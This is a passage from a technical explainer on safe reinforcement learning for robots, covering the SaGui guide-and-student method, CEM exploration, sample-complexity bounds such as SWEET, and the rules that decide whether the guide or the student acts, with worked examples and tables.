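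Suppose the robot has visited N states. For each state s_i, the algorithm finds the distance to the k-th nearest of the others and the volume V_i of a sphere with that radius. Since the sphere contains about k of the N states, the density of visits near s_i is roughly k/(N V_i). Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, so the estimate is

Ĥ = −(1/N) Σ ln( k / (N V_i) ) + ln k − Ψ(k).

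The last two terms correct a bias, and Ψ is the digamma function. States that lie farther apart have larger spheres, which raises the estimated entropy. In one dimension, moving all the visited states ten times farther apart raises the estimate by ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

To improve the policy, the algorithm also has to estimate the entropy of a slightly changed policy from data the old one collected. It therefore weights each state by how much more or less likely the changed policy is to take the path leading there. These weights become unreliable if the two policies differ too much, so each round of changes stops once the distribution of states has shifted by a preset amount.

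#### Adding the safety constraint

Mutti and colleagues excluded dangerous states by assumption. Yang and Spaan keep the estimate and add a safety weight, which corresponds to SaGui's β. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the costs.
2. Set β to max(0, β + λ (average cost per episode − d)), where λ is a step size.
3. Change the policy in small steps that raise the estimated entropy minus β times the discounted cost, until the limit on change is reached.
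4. Discard the data and start again.

For example, if d = 25, the average cost is 40 and λ = 0.01, β rises by 0.15. If the average cost later falls to 15, β drops by 0.10.

This rule removes a weakness of SAC-Lagrangian, in which β follows the cost critic's estimate and can fall while the policy is still unsafe. In CEM, β depends on costs that actually occurred, and the cost critic only helps direct the policy changes in step 3. However, CEM needs fresh data in every round, whereas SAC-Lagrangian can reuse old steps. This matters less in a simulator, where additional episodes take only computing time.

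Step 3 uses discounted costs although the budget is undiscounted, because gradients calculated from a long undiscounted sum are very noisy. Yang and Spaan prove that replacing the excess cost by a strictly increasing function of it leaves the solution unchanged, except that β has to be rescaled. In long episodes, the discounted excess is roughly the undiscounted excess divided by T(1 − γ). With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99 this divisor is 10, so β has to be ten times as large. Nobody has to set this factor by hand, because β keeps rising until the policy meets the budget. (The printed algorithm contains a sign error in step 3: it increases a loss that it should reduce.)

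Yang and Spaan also show that if each policy update comes within ε of the best possible result for the current β, then β converges to within a distance proportional to √ε of its optimal value. This requires a strongly convex objective, which may mean adding a term to the problem. For a neural network, ε is unknown, so the result supports the design of the algorithm but cannot be used to certify a particular guide.

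#### Results with CEM guides

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five environments, with ten runs in each. Three are simple: a flat map with a hazard in the middle, a car that must not go too far left on a hilly track, and a cart that must balance a pole without leaving a certain region. The other two come from Safety Gym. PointGoal has 36 numbers per state and resembles SaGui's dynamic task. CarButton has 56, and its robot car must press the right button while avoiding fixed hazards and moving obstacles.

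The comparison included MEPOL and two versions of SAC-Lagrangian. One version had no reward, which makes it the same kind of guide as MaxEnt. The other received a bonus that grew with the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour.

MEPOL explored widely in all five environments but violated the safety constraint. Both SAC-Lagrangian guides became safe, but they explored fairly well only on the hilly track and with the cart, and poorly on the flat map and in the two Safety Gym tasks. The version with the neighbour bonus generally reached a higher state entropy than the one without a reward. Only CEM explored widely and ended with a safe policy. None of the competing guides used the displacement bonus, so the experiment does not show how much CEM improves on SaGui's own guide.

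Yang and Spaan then used the trained policies as guides for students in PointGoal and CarButton, within the SaGui framework:

- **MEPOL guide:** The student quickly reached high rewards, but was not clearly safer than an agent learning from scratch.
- **SAC-Lagrangian guide without a reward:** The student was safe throughout, but its return was lower than that of an agent learning from scratch.
- **CEM guide:** The student quickly reached high rewards and remained safe during training.

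In SaGui's static task, a MaxEnt guide only made the student slower than a displacement guide did. The second result shows that in these harder tasks, a guide of the same kind gave a worse return than no guide. This is probably because the student imitates an overly cautious policy and also hands control to it after an unsafe step. Safety in the source task is therefore a poor criterion for choosing between guides.

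The result for the student with the MEPOL guide is harder to interpret. Yang and Spaan switched off the rescue rule for this student because an unsafe guide would be poor at rescuing it. The student's high costs may therefore come from imitating an unsafe guide, from having no rescue rule, or from both.

CEM still leaves some choices to the designer. Yang and Spaan tuned k by hand and chose the episode length T to suit the task they expected to follow. They also expect more complex problems to need a compressed version of the state before the entropy estimate becomes useful. The designer would then have to decide which differences between states count as exploration, as with the features f in the displacement bonus.

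### How much exploration is enough?

Neither the displacement bonus nor CEM comes with a bound on how many episodes a guide needs. The theory of reward-free learning has such bounds, mostly for problems with few enough states to list in a table. In the bounds below, which omit constants and logarithmic factors, n is the number of states, m the number of actions, q the number of constraints and T the length of an episode.

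#### Learning the dynamics first

*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) divides learning into two phases. The agent first explores without rewards or costs. It then receives the rewards and costs for the steps it recorded and computes a policy for the task. The first phase therefore produces data and an estimate of the transition probabilities, but no guide policy.

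The agent explores by seeking a bonus that is roughly proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of times it has tried a given action in a given state. After 100 tries the bonus has fallen to about a tenth of its initial size, so going back and forth between two positions soon earns very little. The agent also uses its estimated transition probabilities to plan ahead, which leads it towards familiar states from which it can reach unfamiliar ones.

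Once the costs are known, the algorithm has to find a policy that respects the constraints. With a single cost-return V and a threshold d, the amount by which V exceeds d can be written as

max over 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1 of  θ (V − d).

If V = 9 and d = 5, the maximum is 4, at θ = 1. If V = 3, the maximum is 0, at θ = 0. The weight θ has the same role as SaGui's β, but it cannot exceed 1. A theorem called Fenchel duality extends this formula to several costs and to any convex set of permitted cost-returns.

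The algorithm starts with some value of θ and computes the policy with the lowest weighted cost under the estimated dynamics. It runs this policy for one real episode, compares the observed costs with the permitted ones, and adjusts θ. After many rounds, it outputs a mixture policy that follows one of the computed policies, chosen at random for each episode. To include the reward, the algorithm tests whether any policy can reach a certain return within the constraints, then repeats the test with a higher or lower return until it has narrowed down the highest achievable return.

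For tabular problems, the number of episodes is at most about

min(q, n) T⁴ n m / ε²,

plus a term that matters less when ε is small. Here ε is the permitted error in both the return and the constraints. Miryoosefi and Jin also prove a bound for linear problems with infinitely many states, which depends on the number of features in place of n.

Most of these episodes occur in the exploration phase, but each test used to adjust θ requires about T²/ε² more. These run after the task is known, with intermediate policies whose costs have no limit. The final policy may also exceed a threshold by up to ε. The method therefore suits a laboratory but does not meet SaGui's requirement that training in the target task stay safe.

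#### Staying safe while exploring

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) point out in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* that the method's exploration phase has no safety guarantee either. Their framework, SWEET, must stay safe in both phases. They scale the costs so that each episode's total is at most 1, and require that, with high probability, every policy used for exploration has an expected cost of at most d. They call this zero constraint violation, but the constraint limits the average cost, as in SaGui.

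An agent with no prior knowledge cannot meet this requirement, so Huang and colleagues make two further assumptions. First, the agent is given the cost function and a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most d − κ, where κ is a known positive number. Second, for every constraint the agent faces, now or later, the margin Δ, defined as the threshold minus the lowest achievable cost, is at least some positive number Δ_min.

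SWEET begins with the baseline policy and estimates the transition probabilities from its episodes. For each policy π, it also calculates U(π), an upper bound on how far the predicted cost or reward of π may be from the true value. Once the bound for the baseline policy is small enough, SWEET admits every policy for which

predicted cost + U(π) ≤ d.

Suppose d = 0.10. SWEET can run a policy with a predicted cost of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 0.03, because its true cost is at most 0.09. It cannot run one with a predicted cost of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.08, even though the predicted cost is lower, because the true cost could be 0.12. Among the allowed policies, SWEET runs the one with the largest uncertainty, which improves the estimate where it is weakest. Exploration ends when even this policy has a small U. The agent then receives a reward and possibly a new constraint, and computes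 a policy from its estimated dynamics without further exploration.

The proof is difficult because the later task may require a policy that SWEET was never allowed to try. Huang and colleagues handle this by mixing policies. Suppose an excluded policy is used in one episode out of ten and the baseline policy in the other nine, and the mixture is safe enough to be admitted. The mixture's uncertainty is then small when exploration ends. They construct U to be concave, so the uncertainty of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties of its parts. The excluded policy therefore has at most ten times the uncertainty of the mixture. With a strict enough stopping rule, they can bound the uncertainty of every policy, including those that would have been unsafe to run.

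The resulting bounds for tabular problems are:

| Requirement | Number of episodes, at most about |
|---|---|
| No constraints | T n² m / ε² |
| Safe exploration only | (T n² m / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²) |
| Safe exploration and a new constraint afterwards | (T n² m / Δ²) × (1/(ε² Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) |

The title's claim that safe exploration requires almost no extra samples is true for T, n, m and ε. But it relies on treating Δ, Δ_min and κ as constants, and they can be very small when the threshold is strict. In SaGui's dynamic task, 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000 correspond to a scaled threshold of 0.025. The margin Δ cannot be larger than the threshold, so the factor 1/Δ² is at least 1,600. If the later constraint is equally strict, the first term grows by another factor of at least 1,600.

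The bounds are large even without constraints. For 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 100 steps and an error of 1% of the highest possible return, the bound in the first row of the table is 40 billion episodes. The leading term in Miryoosefi and Jin's bound is the same for one constraint, once ε is converted to their scale. These are worst-case upper limits, and an actual problem may need far fewer episodes. They are of no practical help in deciding when to stop training a guide with 36 continuous readings.

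Huang and colleagues also give a version of SWEET for much larger state spaces, provided the transition probabilities have a hidden low-dimensional structure. This version sometimes has to act at random, which could be unsafe. It does so in at most two steps of an episode, each with probability κ/6, which raises the expected cost by at most κ/3. SWEET reserves that much of the baseline's slack in advance. The agent also needs a set of candidate models that contains the true one, and a procedure that finds the best-fitting model.

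*ActSafe* (2025), by Yarden As and colleagues, applies a similar principle to continuous control. Its agent learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and explores where the model is uncertain, but judges safety by pessimistic predictions. Under regularity assumptions about the dynamics and constraints, As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. They also present a practical version for high-dimensional problems such as control from camera images. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, which is hard to verify for a large neural network.

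### Passing on a policy or a model

SaGui and CEM pass on a policy, while the theoretical methods pass on data or a model of the dynamics. Mutti and colleagues argue for passing on a policy. Their intuition is that a model would be fragile when the environment changes, whereas an exploration policy can be used immediately. Their experiments show that starting from an exploration policy helps an agent learn later tasks, but they do not compare this with passing on a model.

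A policy also depends on the dynamics it was trained under, even if it does not represent them explicitly. If the real floor is more slippery than the laboratory's, a guide that learned to brake half a metre before a hazard will slide into it. A planner with a model of the laboratory floor would make the same mistake, and might do worse, because it searches for the best route according to the model and may choose one that passes very close to the hazard. Designers can prepare a guide for such differences, for instance by adding noise to its actions during training.

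The advantage of a model is that an agent can use it to plan for a new safety threshold or reward. Suppose the laboratory allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode and the customer allows only 5. With an accurate model, an agent can compute a policy for the stricter threshold before it moves. A guide trained for 25 provides only one policy, so its designer would have to retrain it. Similarly, an agent with a model and a reward function can plan a route to the goal, while SaGui's student has to discover the route from experience in the target task.

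Planning of this kind requires the model to cover everything the new task involves. Miryoosefi and Jin, like Huang and colleagues, use the same states in both phases, so they can attach rewards to steps the agent has already recorded. SaGui's source states contain no goal reading. The guide doesn't need goal readings or rewards, but data from the laboratory cannot train the student directly unless someone adds both afterwards.

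The two approaches can also be combined. SWEET requires a safe baseline policy, which Huang and colleagues suggest obtaining from existing engineering solutions, expert demonstrations or training that lowers the cost. A SaGui guide could also serve as the baseline if its designer trained it to a stricter threshold than the target task requires, because the difference between the thresholds would provide the slack κ.

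## Pulling the student towards the guide, and letting go

Once the reward is known, Yang and colleagues train a new policy, although the simplest plan would be to add the goal reading to the guide's inputs and continue training the guide with the reward. They argue that a policy trained for one task is hard to adapt to another, and that reusing it can do harm because the agent meets unfamiliar situations as its behaviour changes.

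Fine-tuning also has a safety drawback, because it uses the guide only as a starting point. Later updates follow the new reward and current cost estimates, and nothing in the objective corrects the policy if it becomes less cautious than the guide. Fine-tuning would also overwrite the guide, which the method still needs during data collection.

The student starts as an untrained network that may drive straight into a hazard, so it also receives a bonus for acting like the guide. The weight of this bonus should start large and shrink later, because a student that copied the guide forever would reach the goal only by chance.

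### The regularised objective

At each step, the student's reward becomes

r′ = r + ω log[ π_G(a | Ξ(s)) / π_S(a | s) ] − α log π_S(a | s).

The last term is the entropy bonus of SAC-Lagrangian. The middle term is the pull towards the guide, and ω is its strength. (Yang writes ϖ for this strength in the thesis, where ω already means the safety weight.)

Suppose the guide brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while the student does each half the time. When the student brakes, the middle term adds ω log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59ω to its reward. When it accelerates, the term is ω log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61ω. The average over the student's actions is −0.51ω, so the student can gain by braking more often. Dividing this average by ω gives the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average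 is zero if the student matches the guide and negative otherwise.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the middle term equals ω log π_G − ω log π_S. Its second half has the same form as the entropy bonus, and the two combine:

r′ = r + ω log π_G(a | Ξ(s)) − (α + ω) log π_S(a | s).

Averaged over the student's actions, −log π_S is the student's entropy H(π_S). The student's objective is therefore

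maximise E[ Σ γ^t ( r_t + ω log π_G(a_t | Ξ(s_t)) + (α + ω) H(π_S(s_t)) ) ],

subject to the same limit on the cost-return as before. (The printed derivation has ω instead of α in front of the entropy term in its first line, but the result is correct.)

This form suits an off-policy algorithm. The guide never changes, so the program can calculate log π_G once, when the agent takes the action, and store it in the replay buffer with the reward. The student's probabilities change with every update, but SAC-Lagrangian already recalculates them for its entropy bonus. An existing implementation needs little more than one extra number per stored step.

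The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters for safety. The formula above averages over the student's actions, so it penalises the student for doing what the guide almost never does. Yang and colleagues' overview diagram shows the reverse order, which averages over the guide's actions and mainly penalises the student for failing to do what the guide does often.

Suppose the guide accelerates towards a hazard with probability 0.001 and the student with probability 0.5. The divergence in the formula is then 2.76, and the one in the diagram is 0.69. As the guide's probability of accelerating approaches zero, the formula's divergence grows without limit, but the diagram's never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. The formula is therefore better for keeping a student away from actions the guide has learned to avoid.

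### Tying the pull to the safety weight

Yang and colleagues set the strength ω equal to the safety weight β, so the pull strengthens while the student appears unsafe and weakens once it appears safe. A constant ω or a fixed schedule would require the designer to guess how long the student will be unsafe.

A high β now increases both the student's penalty on cost and its reward for acting like the guide. The pull towards the guide is especially useful early on, when the student's cost critic is still untrained but the guide's probabilities already reflect what it learned in the source task.

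The pull does share a weakness of the safety weight: it fades too early if the critic underestimates the danger.

In the workshop version, Yang and colleagues specify that the β inside the reward is held constant when the algorithm updates β. Without this rule, the update would count divergence from the guide as an additional cost. β would keep rising until the sum of the cost-return and the accumulated divergence fell to d, so a student well within its budget could be pulled ever more strongly towards the guide merely for behaving differently from it.

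Using one number for both purposes also makes the pull depend on the units of cost. Suppose a designer counts each unsafe step as 2 instead of 1 and doubles the threshold. The safety problem is the same, but a β half as large now gives the same penalty, so the pull is half as strong. Yang and colleagues don't use a separate factor k, with ω = kβ, which would let the designer correct for this.

### One decision near a hazard

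An example with a single decision shows how the pull fades. The guide again brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. Accelerating earns a reward of 1, braking earns 0, and the entropy weight α is 0.1. The example leaves out the penalty on cost to isolate the pull.

If the student accelerates with probability p, its objective is

p (1 + β log 0.1) + (1 − p) β log 0.9 + (α + β) H(p).

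Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = (1 − β log 9) / (α + β).

The 9 appears because the guide is nine times as likely to brake as to accelerate. For any number of actions, the same calculation gives

π_S(a) proportional to exp[ (r(a) + β log π_G(a)) / (α + β) ].

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves that when α = 0, the best policy is proportional to π_G(a) exp(r(a)/β). The student then starts from the guide's probabilities and shifts them towards actions with a higher reward, more so when β is smaller.

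With α = 0.1, the student behaves as follows:

| Safety weight β | Probability of accelerating |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10%, like the guide |
| 2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0 | more than 99.9% |

Most of the change happens near β = 1/log 9 ≈ 0.46, where the student accelerates exactly half the time regardless of α. The pull towards braking outweighs the reward for accelerating only when β is above this value.

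These figures assume an entropy weight of α + β, as the objective requires. However, the student's entropy weight adjusts during training, and Yang and colleagues' published loss functions use only this learned weight, without adding β to it. If the total weight settled at 0.1, the student would almost never accelerate at β = 2, and would accelerate 27% of the time at β = 0.5. With a strong pull, this student repeats the guide's most likely action instead of copying its mixture of actions. This is probably safer near a hazard, but it gives the student less varied experience.

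In a task with many steps, the expected future return replaces the single reward, and it includes the pull towards the guide at later steps. The student therefore also tends to avoid situations where it would have to depart from the guide to reach the goal.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that alternating between evaluating and improving a policy converges to the best policy for this kind of objective. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and a well-defined ratio between the two policies' probabilities. It does not directly apply to SaGui, whose student has continuous actions, approximate critics and a weight that changes during training.

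### Does the guide's influence vanish?

In the 2022 workshop version, Yang and colleagues claim that the influence of β vanishes as the student becomes safe, so the method still solves the original constrained problem. The 2023 paper and the thesis omit this sentence, but both still describe training as gradually eliminating the guide's influence.

The claim holds if the best policy stays below its cost budget, because β then keeps falling towards zero and the pull falls with it. The claim fails in general if the best policy uses the whole budget. A cost-return of exactly d is safe, but it doesn't push β down. In constrained optimisation, the multiplier at the optimum measures how much one more unit of budget would increase the return. If a larger budget would allow a faster route through the hazards, β must stay positive to keep the student from taking that route too often. With ω = β, the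 pull stays as well.

A lasting pull towards the guide does no harm if the student only has to decide how often to take a risk, because the budget already determines that. When the student has other decisions to make, the pull can be harmful because the same β applies in every state, including those without any danger.

Suppose each episode consists of two decisions. Near a hazard, the robot can drive past it, which earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, or brake, which earns and costs nothing. On open floor, it can turn towards the goal, which earns 1, or drive straight on, which earns nothing, and neither action has a cost. The guide drives past the hazard with probability 0.1. It also turns towards the goal with probability 0.1, because it doesn't know where the goal is. The budget is 0.3, and α is again 0.1. With the cost penalty now included, training settles at these values:

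| | Without the pull | With ω = β |
|---|---|---|
| Safety weight β | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Drives past the hazard | 30% | 30% |
| Turns towards the goal | more than 99.9% | 49% |
| Average cost | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average return | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Both students use exactly the permitted cost budget, but the student with the pull misses the goal about half the time on open floor, where turning towards the goal is safe. The bias from the pull therefore reduces the return without changing the cost.

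The example also shows why removing the pull abruptly would be dangerous. With the pull, β settles at 0.46 instead of 1.08, because imitating the guide already discourages the robot from driving past the hazard. If the designer then removed the pull and the student adapted fully before β could rise, the student would drive past the hazard more than 99% of the time. The pull has to weaken slowly enough for β to rise and compensate.

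#### When the bias matters

The size of the bias depends on how the guide behaves in harmless states. If the guide in the example were equally likely to turn or drive straight on, the student would turn towards the goal 86% of the time instead of 49%. It would fail to turn the other 14% of the time because the larger entropy weight α + β makes it act more randomly.

This suggests a disadvantage of the displacement bonus. A guide that acts almost randomly on open floor barely pulls the student in any particular direction there. A guide rewarded for covering distance probably has stronger tendencies, such as keeping up its speed. A student that keeps being pulled towards it would inherit some of them, even where the task requires slow, precise movement.

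Yang and colleagues plot costs and returns but not β, so it is unclear whether SaGui's students had such a bias. In the static task, the robot may be able to avoid the single hazard with a small detour, so the budget may not matter in the end. In the dynamic task, with eight hazards in changing positions, a shorter route through a hazard is more likely to increase the return. Plotting β would show whether the pull persisted. Engineers could also reduce ω slowly after the student becomes safe and check whether the return rises while the cost stays within d.

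Another option would be to make ω proportional to the amount by which the estimated cost-return exceeds d. This excess is zero when the student uses exactly its budget, so the pull could disappear even while β stayed positive. But noise in the cost estimates would switch the pull on and off near the threshold. Nobody has tested this rule in SaGui.

#### A weight that never reaches zero

The softplus function leaves a small pull even when the budget does not bind, because it keeps β above zero. The last part of the decline can also be slow. For small β, one gradient step reduces β by about η β² (d − Q^c), where η is the learning rate. The steps shrink with the square of β, so after many steps β is roughly

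1 / (η (d − Q^c) × number of steps).

In the static task, the discounted threshold is 0.5, so d − Q^c is at most 0.5. With plain gradient steps and the learning rate of 0.001, β would take about 20,000 steps to fall to 0.1 and about 200,000 to fall to 0.01. An optimiser that rescales small gradients, such as Adam, would be much faster.

This remainder rarely matters. In the example with one decision, the pull at β = 0.01 is 0.01 × log 9 ≈ 0.02, compared with a reward of 1. It could still influence the student when two actions have nearly the same reward, or when the guide gives the better action an extremely low probability.

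### What a lasting pull can cost

An experiment without safety constraints gives an idea of how much a persistent pull can reduce performance. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a trained teacher to speed up the training of a new student on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments. The teacher was a small network and the student a much larger one. At training step k, the student minimised its usual reinforcement learning loss plus

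λ_k × cross-entropy between teacher and student.

The cross-entropy averages −log π_S over the teacher's action probabilities. For a fixed teacher, it differs only by a constant from the KL divergence with the policies in the same order as in SaGui's diagram. The states came from the student's own episodes, so the student could also learn in states that the teacher never visited. Schmitt and colleagues intended λ_k to reach exactly zero eventually, which would leave the student to maximise its own reward.

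They compared several ways of setting λ_k. A score of 100 corresponds to human performance, and each figure averages the three best agents of a group trained in parallel:

| Agent | After 1 billion frames | After 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, trained from scratch | 21.6 | 39.7 |
| Large agent, trained from scratch | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Student, λ constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Student, λ constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
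| Student, λ from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ from 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| Student, λ from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Student, λ adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion frames, all these students were well ahead of the large agent trained from scratch, and the choice of λ made little difference. By the end, the students with a constant λ had barely improved on their teacher and were more than ten points behind the large agent trained from scratch. Reducing λ too slowly also hurt final performance, as the students with the two slower declines from λ = 2 ended slightly below that agent.

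A lasting pull towards the guide could harm a SaGui student more than it would Schmitt and colleagues' student. Their teacher had learned the same tasks as the student, so even close imitation produced a useful score. SaGui's guide is trained without a task reward, so imitating it closely would earn little reward. However, β often falls during training, so the pull on a SaGui student is rarely as constant as it is with λ = 1.

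Schmitt and colleagues adjusted λ automatically with population-based training. Many agents learn in parallel, and from time to time an agent copies the network and settings of a better one, sometimes with small random changes to the settings. In the best agents, λ became almost negligible after about 2 billion frames. This works in a simulator, but it would be hard to justify on a real robot that must stay safe, because each agent needs its own experience and many will have poor settings. SaGui's rule needs only one training run, because it uses cost estimates that the student already calculates.

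### Fixed, decaying and adaptive weights

Yang and colleagues tested the choice ω = β in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a method while leaving the others in place. They compared three students in the static task, with ten training runs for each:

- FixReg had a constant ω, which the designer had to choose.
- DecReg had an ω that decreased linearly during training.
- SaGui had ω = β.

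The choice of weight made no difference to safety while the agents collected data, but the students with a fixed or linearly decreasing weight took longer to reach a high return. The workshop version adds that SaGui's student converged faster to a safe and optimal policy.

The ablation does not show how much the pull contributes to safety, or whether the student needs it in this task, because none of the three students trained with ω = 0. The guide also took over after the first cost in each episode, whichever weight the student used, and this rule may have kept the costs low by itself.

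The result on speed is more useful, although it depends on how well Yang and colleagues chose the alternatives. Their published hyperparameters include neither the constant weight nor the rate of decrease. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, linear schedules ended between 50.3 and 60.8, and the best of them beat the automatic adjustment. A better schedule might therefore have matched SaGui. The practical advantage of ω = β is that the designer doesn't have to search for that schedule, which would require repeated training in an environment where violations are not allowed.

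The static task is also a poor test of the lasting bias, because its budget may not bind. A fairer test would repeat the comparison in the dynamic task, with a threshold strict enough to rule out the fastest routes.

### Other ways to hold on and let go

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a rule very similar to ω = β to automated driving. A teacher policy from a source task adds a term to the student's value learning, and the safety multiplier scales this term, so the guidance is stronger while the student is unsafe. If the multiplier stays positive because the best policy uses its whole budget, the guidance persists, as it does in SaGui.

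When the teacher intervenes in the driving method, it takes steps that the student would have been unlikely to choose, and these may be misleading examples for the student's current policy. A single weight cannot solve this problem, so the method reduces the weight of such steps according to how compatible the teacher's and student's action probabilities are. In comparisons at different traffic densities, and in a further test based on the NGSIM traffic recordings, the method achieved a favourable balance between traffic efficiency and safety.

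*PACT* (2026) works in the opposite order, starting with a robot manipulation policy that can already do its task and making it safer step by step. Over N rounds, the method scales the constraint multipliers from 0 to their full value, while a KL term keeps each new policy close to the old one. The changes are gradual because imposing the full constraints at once can push the robot into unfamiliar situations, where it loses its ability to do the task.

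A reference that moves with the policy avoids part of SaGui's bias because it limits how far the policy can change in each round without tying the final policy to the first one. It would not suit a SaGui student at the start of training, however, because the student's previous policy is untrained and contains no information about the hazards.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, and it would be a mistake to let it move freely away from the recorded behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the usual formulation of safe offline methods, in which the policy maximises its return subject to a cost limit and a second constraint, D(π ‖ π_data) ≤ ε. Here π_data is the policy that produced the recordings, D measures the divergence from it, and the tolerance ε stays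 fixed throughout training. Far from the recorded behaviour, the critics can only extrapolate, and if they underestimate a danger, no new experience will correct them. A SaGui student can move further from its guide because it continues to collect data in the target task, where observed costs eventually correct wrong estimates.

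## Choosing whether guide or student acts

The bonus for acting like the guide affects the student only through training, so it can't protect a robot from a student that has barely trained. Before the first update, the student's network has random weights, and the bonus has no effect on its actions. Later the bonus makes unsafe actions less likely, but the student can still take them.

Yang and colleagues showed this in the static task with StuSam, a variant in which the student collects all its own data. This student still received the pull, and over ten runs it learned a policy about as safe and successful as the SaGui student's, but it violated the constraint early in training.

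Hand-written guides have the same limitation. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024) uses emergency procedures as guides, and a fixed weight keeps one of its agents, PIG, close to them. PIG broke the safety constraints less often than an agent without a guide, but still broke them consistently at the start of learning. Two other agents, which used the procedures at a higher level, stayed safe throughout.

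SaGui therefore also controls which policy acts. At each step, a variable b determines the behaviour policy:

π_b(a | s) = π_G(a | Ξ(s)) if b = guide, and π_S(a | s) if b = student.

Yang and colleagues tried two rules for setting b, linear-decay and control-switch.

### Linear-decay and control-switch, step by step

Linear-decay uses two probabilities that both start at 1: p, the probability of choosing the guide, and q, the probability of choosing anew at every step. Each episode runs as follows:

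1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below q, the episode is step-wise. Otherwise it is trajectory-wise.
2. In a trajectory-wise episode, choose the guide with probability p or the student with probability 1 − p. The chosen policy acts until the end.
3. In a step-wise episode, make this choice again before every step.
4. Reduce p and q by the same small amount, which depends on the planned length of training.

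Because p and q start at the same value and fall at the same rate, they are always equal. The mix of episodes therefore changes like this:

| p and q | Step-wise episodes | Guide acts throughout | Student acts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 16% | 64% |

Control-switch has no schedule. In every episode:

1. Put the student in charge.
2. Let the policy in charge act, and record the step.
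3. Store the step in one replay buffer if the student acted and in another if the guide acted.
4. If the student is in charge and the step had a positive cost, put the guide in charge for the rest of the episode.
5. Return to step 2 until the episode ends.

The step with the first cost therefore goes into the student's buffer, and the guide first acts one step later.

A six-step episode illustrates the difference. A robot starts at 0 metres, and a hazard covers 3 to 5 metres on the way to the goal. The student drives the robot forward one metre per step. The guide keeps the robot still outside the hazard, but if it takes over inside, it needs one step to brake and another to back out. For the step-wise episode, p is 0.7 and the random numbers are 0.31, 0.84, 0.12, 0.55, 0.91 and 0.40, so the student acts at steps 2 and 5, where the number exceeds p.

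| Step | Linear-decay, step-wise | Linear-decay, trajectory-wise (student chosen) | Control-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guide, 0 m | student, 1 m | student, 1 m |
| 2 | student, 1 m | student, 2 m | student, 2 m |
| 3 | guide, 1 m | student, 3 m, cost 1 | student, 3 m, cost 1 |
| 4 | guide, 1 m | student, 4 m, cost 1 | guide, 3 m, cost 1 |
| 5 | student, 2 m | student, 5 m, cost 1 | guide, 2 m |
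| 6 | guide, 2 m | student, 6 m | guide, 2 m |
| Total cost | 0 | 3 | 2 |

#### The risk of a fixed schedule

Linear-decay reduces the guide's role whether or not the student has become safe. Consider only trajectory-wise episodes, and let the guide incur 10 unsafe steps per episode and the student 70. The average cost is then

10p + 70(1 − p),

which exceeds the dynamic task's threshold of 25 as soon as p falls below 0.75. If the student has not improved by the time p reaches 0.5, the average is 40. The designer would have to know in advance how fast the student will learn, and in the semi-dynamic and dynamic tasks linear-decay did indeed fail to keep data collection safe.

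Step-wise episodes carry a different risk because the student can interrupt the guide at any moment, while the guide's cost-return describes what happens if the guide keeps acting. At p = 0.9, the student still takes about 100 of 1,000 steps. A few of these in a row can bring the robot to a hazard too fast for the guide to brake in time.

#### Control that never returns to the student

Control-switch adapts to the student. A student that incurs no costs keeps control for the whole episode, while one that acts unsafely loses it quickly. Yang and colleagues also prefer this rule because the student's steps are more valuable for its training than the guide's.

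However, the rule is stricter than the constraint. In the dynamic task, a student that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode counts as safe, yet the guide takes over after the first one. If the unsafe steps come in five separate contacts of five steps each, at random times, the first contact occurs after about 170 steps on average, and the guide acts for the remaining 830 or so. The student therefore rarely practises the later part of the task, and the guide may keep collecting much of the data even after the student has become safe.

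### What control-switch can promise

The switch makes the cost of an episode easy to calculate. Let t be the step with the first cost. All earlier costs are zero, by definition. At step t, the student takes action a_t in state s_t, and from then on the guide acts. Q^c_G(s_t, a_t), the guide's cost-return, measures exactly this case: a given first action, followed by the guide's behaviour. Discounted back to the start of the episode, the expected cost after a switch at t is γ^t Q^c_G(s_t, a_t). Therefore

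cost-return of π_b = E[ γ^t Q^c_G(s_t, a_t) ],

where an episode without any cost counts as zero. Since γ^t is never more than 1, the behaviour policy is safe if Q^c_G(s_t, a_t) ≤ d wherever the switch occurs. This holds however bad the student is, because a bad student only makes switches earlier and more frequent.

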